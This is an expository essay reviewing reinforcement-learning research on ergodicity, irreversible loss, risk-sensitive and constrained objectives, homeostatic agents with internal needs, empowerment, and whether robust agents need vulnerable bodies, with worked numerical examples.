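Average reward can mislead even when future rewards aren't discounted. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so an algorithm that compares average points per trip will choose the direct route.

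A robot that always goes through the crowd has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. It earns an average of 8,910 points over its lifetime, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. Over any fixed number of trips from 23 upwards, the safe route has the higher expected total.

This example therefore illustrates the effect of episode length more than the effect of averaging. If each trip is a separate episode, the reset supplies a new robot every time, and the crowd looks like a good bet. If one episode covers a robot's working life, an ordinary expected total favours the safe route, even if the robot doesn't mind being destroyed.

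The average per trip can be the right guide for an operator with a thousand robots, who loses some every week and buys more. The direct route earns an extra 9.1 points per trip and destroys one robot in a hundred trips, so it is the better choice if a replacement costs less than 910 points. This holds only if the losses are independent. Lehman and colleagues warn that copies of one policy tend to fail together, for example when hundreds of driverless cars meet the same rare weather on the same day. The risk of losing a whole fleet of identical agents at once may therefore be much closer to the risk of losing a single agent than the fleet's size suggests.

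Similar reasoning applies to language-model agents, which work through long chains of steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any error is fatal, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. But small risks compound into near-certain failure only when the agent cannot undo its errors, and most errors in software are not fatal. An agent can run its code, see an error and fix it, which helps to explain how recent models can finish tasks that take skilled people many hours.

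### A bet that ruins almost everyone

A longer episode does not help when the losses themselves multiply. In a standard example, which Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, also use, a player tosses a fair coin over and over. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so mean wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical change per round is therefore

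√0.9 ≈ 0.95

which is a loss of about 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while the median player has about 0.5 per cent of it left. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. Only about one player in a hundred does as well as the mean. A few enormous fortunes hold the average up, and as the game goes on, fewer and fewer players have them.

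A quantity is also called ergodic if its average over many players at one moment equals its average for a single player over a very long time. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. In training with resets, each episode is like a new player starting with a full purse, and the algorithm maximises the average over all episodes. After deployment, the agent may not get another purse if it loses the first.

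According to Baumann and colleagues, average-reward methods have the same problem because they still average over possible outcomes before averaging over time. An agent using them would therefore bet everything on every toss.

A player who can choose how much to stake has a better option. If f is the fraction of wealth at risk in each round, mean wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05f, which is largest when the player stakes everything. The typical growth factor is

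√[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)]

which is largest at f = 0.25, where typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. Above f = 0.5 the typical player loses money. This is an instance of the Kelly criterion, a rule from the 1950s for sizing bets.

### Whether people already think this way

Ole Peters and his collaborators have built a school of thought called ergodicity economics on this example. In standard theory, people choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is the subjective value of an amount of money. On this view, somebody who refuses the coin game may simply dislike risk. Peters and Adamou instead model people as maximising the long-run growth of their wealth. They think a dislike of risk isn't needed to explain the refusal, because anyone who wants to be richer in the long run should refuse.

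The two theories often recommend the same choice. When gains and losses multiply wealth, maximising its growth is the same as maximising the expected value of its logarithm, which economists have used as a utility function for centuries. Peters and Adamou prove a more general correspondence and derive from it the testable prediction that a person's apparent taste for risk should change when gains and losses begin to multiply instead of add.

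Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject both the criticism and the proposed replacement. Expected utility, they reply, ranks options that a person may face only once. It makes no claim about averages over time, so it cannot be making a false one. They also offer a counterexample to growth as a goal. Someone with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes that run for three rounds:

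- Process A divides the person's wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves less than a cent.
- Process B multiplies it by ten in almost every case, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros.

Process B has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the person with 10 million dollars. Almost everyone would choose it, yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the tiny chance of near-total loss lowers B's growth rate so much.

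The counterexample works for three rounds, but it would weaken over a million, because the catastrophe would then almost certainly happen. It also raises a practical problem for machines. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that maximised long-run growth would refuse any action with the slightest chance of a total loss, which for a delivery robot might include leaving the depot.

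The experimental evidence is disputed too. In the main early study, people seemed more cautious in a multiplicative game than in an additive one. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters paid out on only 10 of 312 rounds and capped the winnings. They also argue that multiplicative games are harder to understand, which alone could make people cautious. Peters and Adamou regard more recent experiments as robust support.

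Designers of artificial agents do not need to settle the economists' argument, because they choose what the agent maximises rather than having to discover it. An ordinary learner will bet sensibly if they reward it for growth in the logarithm of wealth.

### Teaching a learner to bet

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tried this with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Their agent started each game with 100 units and chose what fraction to stake on each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. They then trained another agent the same way, but rewarded it with the change in the logarithm of its wealth.

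| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent had learned to do what it was rewarded for, which was to achieve high average wealth. When the researchers ran its policy a million times, enough lucky runs occurred to raise the mean to about 48,000, well above the cautious agent's, even though the first agent went broke in almost all of its runs.

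The logarithm suits this game because wealth multiplies, but a designer will not usually know the right formula. Baumann and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that estimates one from past returns, and it also produced agents that usually won. They then tried it on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. The new method did slightly better than the ordinary one at balancing a pole twice as long, and it was the only one that still worked on a robot arm with a link 50% longer.

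Each of these comparisons is based on five runs, and Baumann and colleagues say in their later paper that this approach and two similar ones have been tried only in fairly simple settings. Still, a change in the arm's reward made it more robust to a change in its own body, without anyone making the arm easier to break.

### Practice with few resets

Resets also take a lot of work outside a simulator. A robot that practises closing a door needs somebody to open it again after each attempt, often thousands of times. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Archit Sharma and colleagues, introduced EARL, a benchmark built around this difficulty. In EARL, simulated robots practise tasks such as moving a mug, closing a door and fitting a peg into a hole, and are reset only after very long stretches.

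The researchers compared a standard learning algorithm with frequent resets, the same algorithm with almost no resets, and methods designed to work without frequent resets. On the door task, reducing the resets took the standard algorithm from succeeding nearly every time to almost never succeeding. Once the door was shut, or the arm had drifted somewhere useless, the robot collected little experience worth learning from. A method that alternated between doing the task and undoing it learned to close the door reliably. It failed on the peg task, which the standard algorithm could master with frequent resets.

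Some of a trained agent's apparent skill depends on someone resetting its environment. But the agents in these tasks needed practice from useful starting points rather than a fear of loss, and a second policy could provide that practice by reopening the door.

In *You Only Live Once* (2022), Annie Chen and colleagues gave an agent data from earlier attempts at a task, then required it to complete the task once, in changed conditions, with no reset or help. A simulated runner with data from flat ground, for example, had to deal with hurdles. Ordinary fine-tuning adapted too slowly because it gave a stuck agent no incentive to return to familiar situations. The researchers added a reward for returning to states like those in the earlier data, with more weight on states closer to success. Methods of this kind were 20 to 60 per cent more successful than the alternatives.

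The runner could bump into a hurdle repeatedly and try again, although the name suggests a fight for survival. Both projects test whether an agent can recover on its own, but not what it does when recovery is impossible.

### One character in *NetHack*

*NetHack*, with its single character, comes closer to that test. In the 2021 competition, where agents tended to linger on the early levels, the median score of programs with hand-written rules was more than four times that of learned agents. No entrant came close to winning the game. The people who wrote the rules already knew a great deal about what kills a character, which the learned agents had to discover.

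Permanent death applied equally to both kinds of entrant, so it cannot explain the gap. Both people and learned agents can also start a new game of *NetHack* after dying and use what they learned from earlier ones. A learned agent might go through millions of games in training, and human experts have usually lost many characters and read other players' advice.

Language models can start with the advice. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, tests them on *NetHack* and several easier games without first training them on those games. It measures progress in *NetHack* by how far a character gets, scaled by how often human players who got that far went on to win. When the benchmark came out in late 2024, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5 per cent on this measure. Models have become far more capable since then, so the figure is not a current limit.

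How the models failed is more informative than their scores. Models that could explain that rotten food is dangerous still ate it in the game. They had the information that a loss was permanent and could identify its cause, but they did not use this when choosing what to do.

### Writing the loss into the objective

If training leaves irreversible loss out, designers can put it back without giving the agent a body. A flat penalty is the crudest way, and the three-lives example showed how it can misfire. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm apart. The agent maximises its expected reward while its expected cost, such as the number of collisions, stays within a budget d:

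maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

A common method penalizes the agent for each unit of the quantity being limited. The penalty per unit rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under it.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that an animal's goal is often to keep its essential variables within limits rather than to maximise them. They add that maximising the average of a single reward cannot represent a goal such as gathering food within a "survival budget".

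Suppose an animal will accept an average risk of death of at most 1 per cent a day. Each day it can get ten units of food in a meadow at a risk of 2 per cent, four units in a hedge at a risk of 1 per cent, or no food in a burrow at no risk. Going to the meadow every day exceeds the limit, so if the animal must go to the same place every day, the hedge is best. But if it spends half its days in the meadow and half in the burrow, it gets an average of five units a day at the same average risk as the hedge. No fixed penalty for death makes that mixture the single best plan. If the penalty is below 500 units of food, the animal should go to the meadow every day, and if it is above 500, the animal should never leave the burrow. At exactly 500, the meadow, the burrow and any mixture of the two are equally good.

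A risk constraint that looks strict for one trip may be lax over a lifetime. If the delivery robot is allowed a risk of 0.25 per cent per trip, it can go through the crowd a quarter of the time, and it will have about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 trips. A limit of 5 per cent for all 1,000 trips would allow it to go through the crowd only five times.

Risk-sensitive objectives change what the agent maximises, for example by penalising variation in the total reward or concentrating on the worst few per cent of outcomes. Lehman and colleagues give the example of two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, one give or take 5 minutes and the other give or take 20. An ordinary learner rates them equally, but a passenger with a train to catch would prefer the first. The choice of formula matters, though. When Baumann and colleagues gave their gambler a popular risk-averse objective,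 it learned to stake nothing, which kept its 100 units safe but gave up all the growth that a moderate stake would have brought.

Another approach trains the agent to preserve its ability to return to its starting state. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the start. The reset policy also estimated how likely it was to succeed from each state, and when the estimate fell too low, it took over before the task policy could do something irreversible. This reduced the number of manual resets and unsafe actions. The agent learned which states it could not return from, but its designers still had to specify which states counted as a successful return.

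### Someone has to foresee the loss

All these methods require someone to specify what the agent should protect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which an agent must cross a small grid where a box blocks the way. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A hidden score deducts 10 points if the box ends up in the corner. In this and similar tests, two standard algorithms pursued the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score, as the researchers expected, because the agents had no information that the box mattered.

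A designer could list in the reward everything the agent should protect, such as the box, the vase, the furniture and the cat, but Leike and colleagues call such lists "labor-intensive and brittle". They would prefer an agent that generally avoids doing anything irreversible, so that nobody has to think of the box beforehand. But almost every action is irreversible in some respect, and a robot cook that refused to break eggs would be useless. Somebody still has to decide which irreversible changes the agent should avoid, and its behavior is likely to depend heavily on that decision.

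Lehman and colleagues argue that their objection about what experimenters must anticipate applies to safe reinforcement learning, where the experimenter also chooses the reward and the measure of risk. They add that optimising against a list of known risks can make the unknown ones worse. Before the 2007 financial crisis, for example, lenders relied on models in which large numbers of risky mortgages would not default together. Because the models made these loans look safe, lenders issued more of them.

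This is a strong objection to the claim that a better objective is enough, but it does not yet support giving the agent a vulnerable body. The box in the corner does not harm the agent that pushed it there, however fragile that agent is. An agent also cannot learn from its own destruction, so its knowledge of the danger has to come from its designer, its ancestors or a smaller accident that it survived.

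*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) builds on the last of these by proposing systems that improve through exposure to many small shocks, under limits that keep failures recoverable, so that they are better prepared for a large one. Someone must still judge which shocks are small, and the practice helps only if the large shock resembles them in some way. Lehman and colleagues would rather have agents recognise that a situation is new and adapt to it on the spot, but they do not claim to know how to build such an agent.

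Agents with internal needs offer a compromise. The designer of a robot that protects its battery charge and temperature must specify those quantities, but does not have to list every event that might threaten them.

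## Experiments with agents that must keep themselves running

If a designer rewards a robot with a fixed number of points for every unit of charge it draws, the robot has an incentive to stay at the charger after its battery is full. Animals mostly stop eating when they have had enough, because the value of food depends on their condition. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this dependence into reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since put agents with internal needs into changing environments, and a few have given them bodies or learning processes that can deteriorate.

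### Reward as relief from need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives each of the agent's essential variables a set point, the level at which the agent is in its best condition. Drive is the distance between the agent's present internal state and the set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of drive to the psychologist Clark Hull and define reward as the amount by which an event reduces it:

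reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the agent has a single variable, its energy level h, with a set point of 10, and that drive is the squared distance:

d(h) = (10 − h)²

The value of two units of food then depends on how hungry the agent is.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
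| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal earns the agent five times as many points at level 4 as at level 8, and at level 10 it leaves the agent worse off. Hoarding therefore stops earning points, whereas the boat in *CoastRunners* could keep collecting them from the same three targets indefinitely. The agent also gains nothing by starving itself so that it can eat, because it loses 4 points when it drops from 10 to 8 and regains at most 4 from the meal that restores it. If a designer rewarded meals without penalizing hunger, the agent could gain points by repeatedly starving itself and eating.

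An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its deviations from the set point as small as possible over time. Write d₀ for the drive at the start, d₁ for the drive one step later, and so on. For any path that ends at the set point, the discounted rewards add up to

R = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent cannot change d₀, so it maximizes its reward by minimizing the sum in the second bracket, its discounted future drive. This result depends on discounting. If γ is exactly 1, the second term disappears, and an agent at level 4 collects 36 points for returning to 10 whether it eats immediately or after a year of hunger.

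Because the agent learns about its future drive, it can act before anything is wrong. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell shortly before its surroundings turn cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, whereas a simple thermostat would wait for the temperature to drop. Shivering early pushes the animal's temperature above the set point for a while but makes the later drop smaller.

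Researchers must choose the formula for drive, and their choice determines much of this behaviour. Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If its drive is the sum of the squared distances, a meal of 3 units earns a reward of 9 whether or not the agent is thirsty. If its drive is the straight-line distance to the set point, it starts at √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the meal reduces it to 4, for a reward of 1. Without the thirst, the same meal would earn 3. Yoshida and colleagues report that animals show this kind of competition, in which one need weakens the appeal of whatever satisfies another.

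The squared formula also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed 2 units of food is worth 20, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth an average of 16 (32 or 0). The same caution would kill an agent in the position of the small bird that needed ten seeds to survive the night, because the safe choice meant certain death. An agent can die by following its drive because drive is only a stand-in for survival.

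The method does not require hunger to damage the agent. The energy level may be a number that affects only the reward, in which case the agent has needs without being vulnerable.

### A classifier that alters its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, connected an internal need to the agent's ability to learn. The experiment tests part of Man and Damasio's 2019 proposal for self-protecting machines, though it involves no robot. The agent is a neural network that classifies small pictures. One version uses handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and another uses articles of clothing from a similar collection, Fashion-MNIST.

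The network's vulnerable part is its learning rate, which sets how far each training example moves its weights. Some digits raise the rate and others lower it, so the digits the network is shown affect how well it will learn from the next ones. If the rate is too low, the network cannot learn, and if it is too high, each new picture overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones. The network can accept or decline a digit's effect. In the published pseudocode, it predicts which digit it has been shown, simulates the associated change in learning rate, and makes the change only if its simulated accuracy rises.

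The researchers then made the environment unreliable by swapping labels. After a swap, the correct answer for a picture of a three might be "eight", and vice versa. Engineers call this concept shift, because the pictures stay the same while their correct labels change. The fastest condition had 500 swaps per epoch, or one pass through the training pictures. If each epoch covered all 60,000 pictures in the MNIST training set, a swap came about every 120 pictures.

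In 20 replicates, Man and colleagues compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted at random. The last network tested whether any variation in the rate would be enough. When the labels never changed, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than the constant-rate network. Its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest, because the constant-rate network's accuracy then fell to near chance, roughly one correct answer in ten.

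A running average shows why the learning rate matters so much here. Suppose a learner updates an estimate after each observation by

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observation − old estimate)

where η is the learning rate. After n observations, a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the original estimate remains. With η at 0.001, about 89 per cent of an outdated belief survives 120 observations, and with η at 0.05, only about 0.2 per cent does. The faster learner pays for this in a stable world, since every unusual observation pulls it off course. A neural network is far more complicated but faces the same compromise, which fits the pattern of a small loss in calm conditions and a large gain in turbulent ones.

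A revised 2024 abstract of *Need is All You Need* makes the modest claim that adding vulnerability to a learner "can confer some benefits". This version reports that the homeostatic networks also coped well when the speed of change varied.

### Vulnerability or a better learning rate

The constant network was a weak baseline in the fastest condition, because a rate that suits stable labels is likely to be much too slow when labels change every few seconds of training. A fairer comparison would use the best constant rate for each speed of change. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their design with Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step for each weight based on its recent corrections. Adam might also have performed poorly with swapped labels, but many engineers would have tried it first. Both sets of pictures are also simple by current standards.

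A more serious difficulty is that the homeostatic network used information that the other two did not. It tested each possible change in its learning rate against its own accuracy and kept only the improvements. The constant network never changed its rate, and the wandering one changed it without regard to accuracy. The homeostatic network might therefore have won because it tuned its learning rate, with the digits merely providing changes to try.

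The pseudocode adds to this doubt. The abstract describes a network whose "own computing substrate" stands in a vulnerable relation to the objects it classifies, which suggests that misreading a harmful digit as a helpful one would harm the network. But in the pseudocode, the learning rate depends on the predicted label, and the digit's true identity has no influence at that step. If the network mistakes a three for an eight, it gets the effect of an eight, which it has just tested and found useful. If the experiment's code works the same way, the only consequence of a misreading is the ordinary correction that any classifier receives.

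A direct test would need at least two further networks:

| Network | Digits push its learning rate | It can accept or decline a change |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | Yes | Yes |
| Exposed | Yes, according to the true digit | No |
| Tuner | No | Yes, using the same accuracy test on changes it proposes itself |
| Constant | No | No |

The important comparison is with the tuner, which would have the same range of learning rates, the same number of chances to change and the same simulated test of accuracy as the homeostatic network, but would not be affected by any digit. If the tuner matched the homeostatic network at 500 swaps per epoch, tuning would explain the result. If it fell behind, depending on the digits must help in some way, perhaps because the network learns more about digits that affect it. The exposed network would show how much the digits harm a learner that cannot protect itself.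 The researchers would also need a version of the homeostatic network in which the true digit sets the effect, so that a mistake harms the network's body.

Other work shows that a learner can adjust to a changing world without any artificial need. In *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024) trained networks that model how quickly their data are changing. A drift term pulls the weights back towards the random values from which training starts, and the method adapts the strength of that pull. They report good results in classification and reinforcement learning when conditions change. They did not test label swaps in the same form as Man and colleagues, so the two methods have not been compared directly. The soft-reset method gets its flexibility from a kind of reset, which critics of failure without consequences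 want to remove.

### Robots that recovered from inverted vision

An older experiment, which Man and colleagues mention as a forerunner of theirs, used unstable activity in a robot's own network as the signal to relearn. In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo used artificial evolution to design controllers for simulated robots with two light sensors and two motors. The robots had to approach a series of lights.

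Each artificial neuron had a range of acceptable activity. While its activity stayed within the range, its connections kept their strengths. When the activity rose too high or fell too low, a local rule changed those strengths until the activity returned to the range. Selection favoured robots that reached the lights and also kept their neurons within range, so in successful robots the two tended to occur together.

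Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during evolution. Robots that had turned towards a light now turned away from it. This pushed the activity of some neurons out of their ranges, and the connections started to change. After a long period of poor performance, robots began to approach the lights again. People who wear goggles that invert their vision also adapt after some days, and this comparison inspired the experiment's title.

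The mechanism is close to Ashby's homeostat, with neural activity in place of the angle of a magnet. In both systems, leaving the permitted range causes no real harm. A robot whose neurons left their range kept rewiring itself, but it did not lose a sensor or run out of fuel. The experiment is therefore good evidence that internal regulation can produce recovery from a change the robot was not trained for, but it provides no evidence about bodily vulnerability.

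Recovery also depended on the link that evolution had made between steady neural activity and approaching lights. Regulation restores the regulated variables, which may not include performance on the task. In principle, a robot could regain steady activity while circling in the dark, and its rules would then make no further changes. Animals face a similar risk when they become used to a bad situation.

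### A separate learner for each need

Most agents with internal needs have several, and these can conflict. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two ways of managing such needs. Each agent moved around a grid where different places supplied different resources. Its internal levels kept falling, and it had to hold all of them near their set points.

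The first kind of agent combined its needs into one total drive and trained a single network to reduce it. The second kind had a separate network for each need, trained only on changes in that need's variable. To choose a move, the agent added up the values its networks gave each option. For example, a food network might give a step to the left a value of 5 and a step to the right a value of 1, while a water network gives them 0 and 3. The totals are 5 and 4, so the agent goes left. Once the agent has eaten, the food network's values fall and the water network's values determine the next move.

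The agents with separate networks coped better when the resources moved and scaled better as the researchers added needs. Dulberg and colleagues attribute much of this to exploration. A single-network agent explores only if its designer makes it move at random now and then, but an agent with separate networks explores anyway, because it leaves the place that satisfied its last need to meet whichever need is now most pressing. Each network also has a simpler task to learn, since it can ignore whatever does not affect its own variable.

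Both kinds of agent had the same needs, set points and world, so the improvement came from how the designers divided up the learning. An argument from vulnerability implies no difference between them. The result instead supports the narrower idea that having several needs gives an agent a useful reason to move around and a convenient way to split a difficult problem.

### Keeping many futures open

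Some researchers have tried to do without a set point. Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024). An agent following this principle tries to make its future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible, and receives no reward for food, safety or anything else. Entropy measures this variety. It is zero when only one outcome is possible and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two are equally likely. A dead agent has only one possible future, which has zero entropy, so the agent avoids death without being given a penalty for it.

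A small example shows how caution emerges. Suppose that on safe ground an agent always has two harmless moves. Choosing between them at random gives it ln 2 of entropy at every step, and with γ at 0.9 these amounts add up to V = 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. Now place the agent for one step at the edge of a cliff, where one move leads to safe ground and the other is fatal. The probabilities that maximise its total entropy favour the safe move by

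e^(γV) to 1

which here is 2⁹, or 512, to 1. The agent behaves almost randomly on safe ground and almost predictably at the edge. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe the same contrast in published simulations, where agents moved directly to food when their energy was low and behaved more variably when it was not.

The agent still jumps once in about 513 visits to the edge, because a little unpredictability there is worth the risk to it. Although the threat of death stays the same, the odds against jumping depend heavily on γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and the agent jumps a third of the time. With γ at 0.99, they rise to 2⁹⁹ to 1, and a jump becomes practically impossible.

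Under this principle, nobody has to list what is good for the agent, but the agent still has to know what will kill it. The agent at the cliff has a correct model of both moves. If it had never met a cliff and its model treated the fatal move as a step onto ordinary floor, it would rate the two moves as equally varied and choose between them at random.

### An agent that asks for protection

For *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an "embodied mortal agent," which survives longer if it learns how to speak to others. It has a simulated body with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in English, and the agent replies in one of four ways. The partner may then protect it from the environment for the rest of that encounter.

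| Response | Basic damage from responding | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse in silence | 0 | None |
| Refuse, but appeal for protection | 0.25 | Yes |
| Answer, and appeal for protection | 1.75 | Yes |
| Answer, and propose protection in return | 1.75 | Yes |

Each encounter without protection adds four units of basic damage. The body becomes more fragile as health falls, until the same event does almost twice as much damage as at the start. An agent that always refused in silence would die after about 61 encounters. Answering takes 1.5 units more than merely appealing, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of protection by at least about 37.5 percentage points.

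A fixed program turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its style, and another writes out the chosen reply in set wording, so the agent does not learn to produce language. The agent learns which replies tend to win protection from a given partner after a given style of request. It counts past successes and failures, giving more weight to those that followed requests like the present one, and combines what it knows about this partner with what it has learned from others. It then estimates how each reply would affect its remaining life.

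In one social world, scripted partners responded better to an appeal when it followed a polite request, and to a proposed exchange when it followed a brusque, businesslike request. In another, partners had the opposite preferences. Chen and Chen gave each agent 60 encounters, then tested it with new requests and new partners. Agents from the two worlds had learned opposite habits, while agents from a third world with no such pattern showed no consistent preference. When the researchers shuffled the remembered styles but left the rest of the memory unchanged, the learned habit largely disappeared.

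The researchers repeated the main experiments in two separate groups of 200 lives. On average, the full agent outlived a version that ignored the style of the request and the partner's identity by 1.4 encounters in one group and 1.6 in the other, a gain of 5 to 6 per cent. Memory of individual partners mattered more when a partner's preferences were the opposite of everyone else's in that world. Agents that could learn about that partner lived more than three encounters longer than agents that relied on their general experience, a modest gain in robustness to unusual partners.

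To isolate the effect of mortality, Chen and Chen copied each experienced agent into three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent took damage during an encounter, but a reset restored its health before the next one. In the third, its health never changed. The agents without lasting damage still chose replies based on the style of the request, and the right reply still made protection more likely. The mortal agents adjusted their choices to their health slightly more than the others did, by 0.016 in one group and 0.017 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

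Part of this comparison follows from the design. The researchers restored the reset agents' health between encounters, so a better reply could not affect their health at the start of the next one. The small difference in behaviour also has two possible causes, because the conditions differed both in whether damage lasted and in what the agents were trying to achieve. Mortal agents chose replies by their expected remaining life, while the others maximised a separate score that gave 4 points for protection and deducted the cost of the reply.

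The experiment gives little support to the idea that the threat of death improves learning. The researchers copied the agents only after every agent had formed its habits in a mortal body, so they did not test whether an agent that can be reset from the start learns more slowly. The learning rule only counts which replies won protection and would work in an indestructible body. No agent in the three main groups died during the 60 formative encounters. Chen and Chen present the study as a demonstration that body, language and lasting consequences play separate parts in one system. They tested a single configuration with scripted partners and a body whose workings the agent knew in advance, and they say their evidence does not establish how robust the effects are.

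### From mortality to generalisation

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a general account of why lasting consequences might nonetheless matter. Their framework starts from terminal states that no outside reset can undo, and it adds three definitions:

- Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states with its present sensors, actuators and policy.
- Health is the likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some period.
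- Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.

A delivery robot sliding down a wet bank towards a canal has already lost its integrity if it can do nothing to stop the slide, even though every part still works. A robot with a worn wheel on a dry road has kept its integrity but is less healthy, because more of the hazards it might meet would now destroy it. Vulnerability in this sense comes in degrees, and it includes damage that reduces an agent's options long before the agent's existence is threatened.

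To stay away from terminal states for a long time, they argue, an agent should preserve its empowerment, its capacity to influence what happens next. Information theory gives this a precise form. If A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent observes afterwards, empowerment is the most information that the actions can carry about the observation:

E = max I(A; S)

where the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing actions and the unit is the bit. In a predictable world it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent on a grid that can stay put or step in four directions has five possible outcomes in the open, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three, or 1.6 bits. At the bottom of a pit it has one, and its empowerment is zero.

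Seeking empowerment differs from seeking novelty. The *Pokémon Red* agent that stopped to watch the animated water kept seeing new screens, but it did not control them, so the water would have added nothing to its empowerment. Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. A room with 16 different levers offers 4 bits at the next step, more than the open floor does, but if the door locks behind the agent, it may lose everything it could have done later. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore base their case on long horizons.

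In their account of generalisation, an agent in a world with terminal states must keep its options open to last. To do so over a long period, it must predict how its actions will affect the world and how the world will affect its sensors and motors. This requires a model of causes and effects instead of a list of responses that worked in particular situations. Knowledge of causes carries over to new situations, so the agent should generalise better. When the agent predicts a loss of integrity that it cannot immediately resolve, the prediction acts as a form of stress, which signals that it should revise its model or policy more deeply. Di Paolo's robots had a simple version of this signal, since their connections changed only when their neural activity left its range.

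The weakest step in the argument is the one from long-term survival to causal knowledge. In a stable world, an agent can survive for a long time on fixed responses, as many animals do, without learning anything that would help it if the world changed. The argument is stronger for a world that keeps changing, but an agent that nothing can hurt might also gain causal knowledge from practice in such a world.

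Empowerment is also hard to compute. With five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion different sequences of 20 steps, so an agent has to estimate its long-term options from a learned model. The estimate will be good where the model is good, which is mostly in familiar conditions. When an agent meets something new, it needs to know how its options have changed, but its model may be wrong about them. Empowerment gives the agent a reason to improve its model but doesn't identify which part is wrong.

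The evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite is narrower than their conclusion. They report that agents that used their internal bodily state to choose between policies outperformed standard designs, by a wider margin in more complex environments. This supports giving an agent information about its own condition. The simulations of maximum occupancy show that an agent can become purposeful near danger without a specific reward for survival. Another result concerns when agents help their partners.

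None of these results, as they describe them, compares a mortal agent with an otherwise identical one that is reset, then tests both in an unfamiliar world. They call for research into whether sensitivity and vulnerability make agents more adaptable, and this comparison looks feasible with the kinds of simulated damage they list. The two agents would need the same objective, amount of practice and information about their bodies, so that only the permanence of the damage differed.

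## Whether robust agents need bodies that can be harmed

Robust agents may not need bodies that can be harmed, even if lasting harm helps an agent adapt. The claim that they do need such bodies is stronger than the claim that harm helps, and it is easier to test, because a single robust agent without such a body would refute it. Whether an agent counts as a counterexample depends on the sort of body the claim requires and the kind of robustness it concerns.

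### Four claims about what robustness requires

The strongest claim is that a robust agent needs a living body. Froese and Ziemke come closest to making it. They think only a system that produces and maintains itself can have its own goals, and they expect robustness to follow from having them. Jaeger and his colleagues trace the ability to handle ill-defined situations to an organism's need to maintain itself. Both theories are mainly about meaning, so their supporters can accept that lifeless machines do well at particular tasks. If a lifeless machine matched an animal in one kind of robustness, the claim would be false for that kind.

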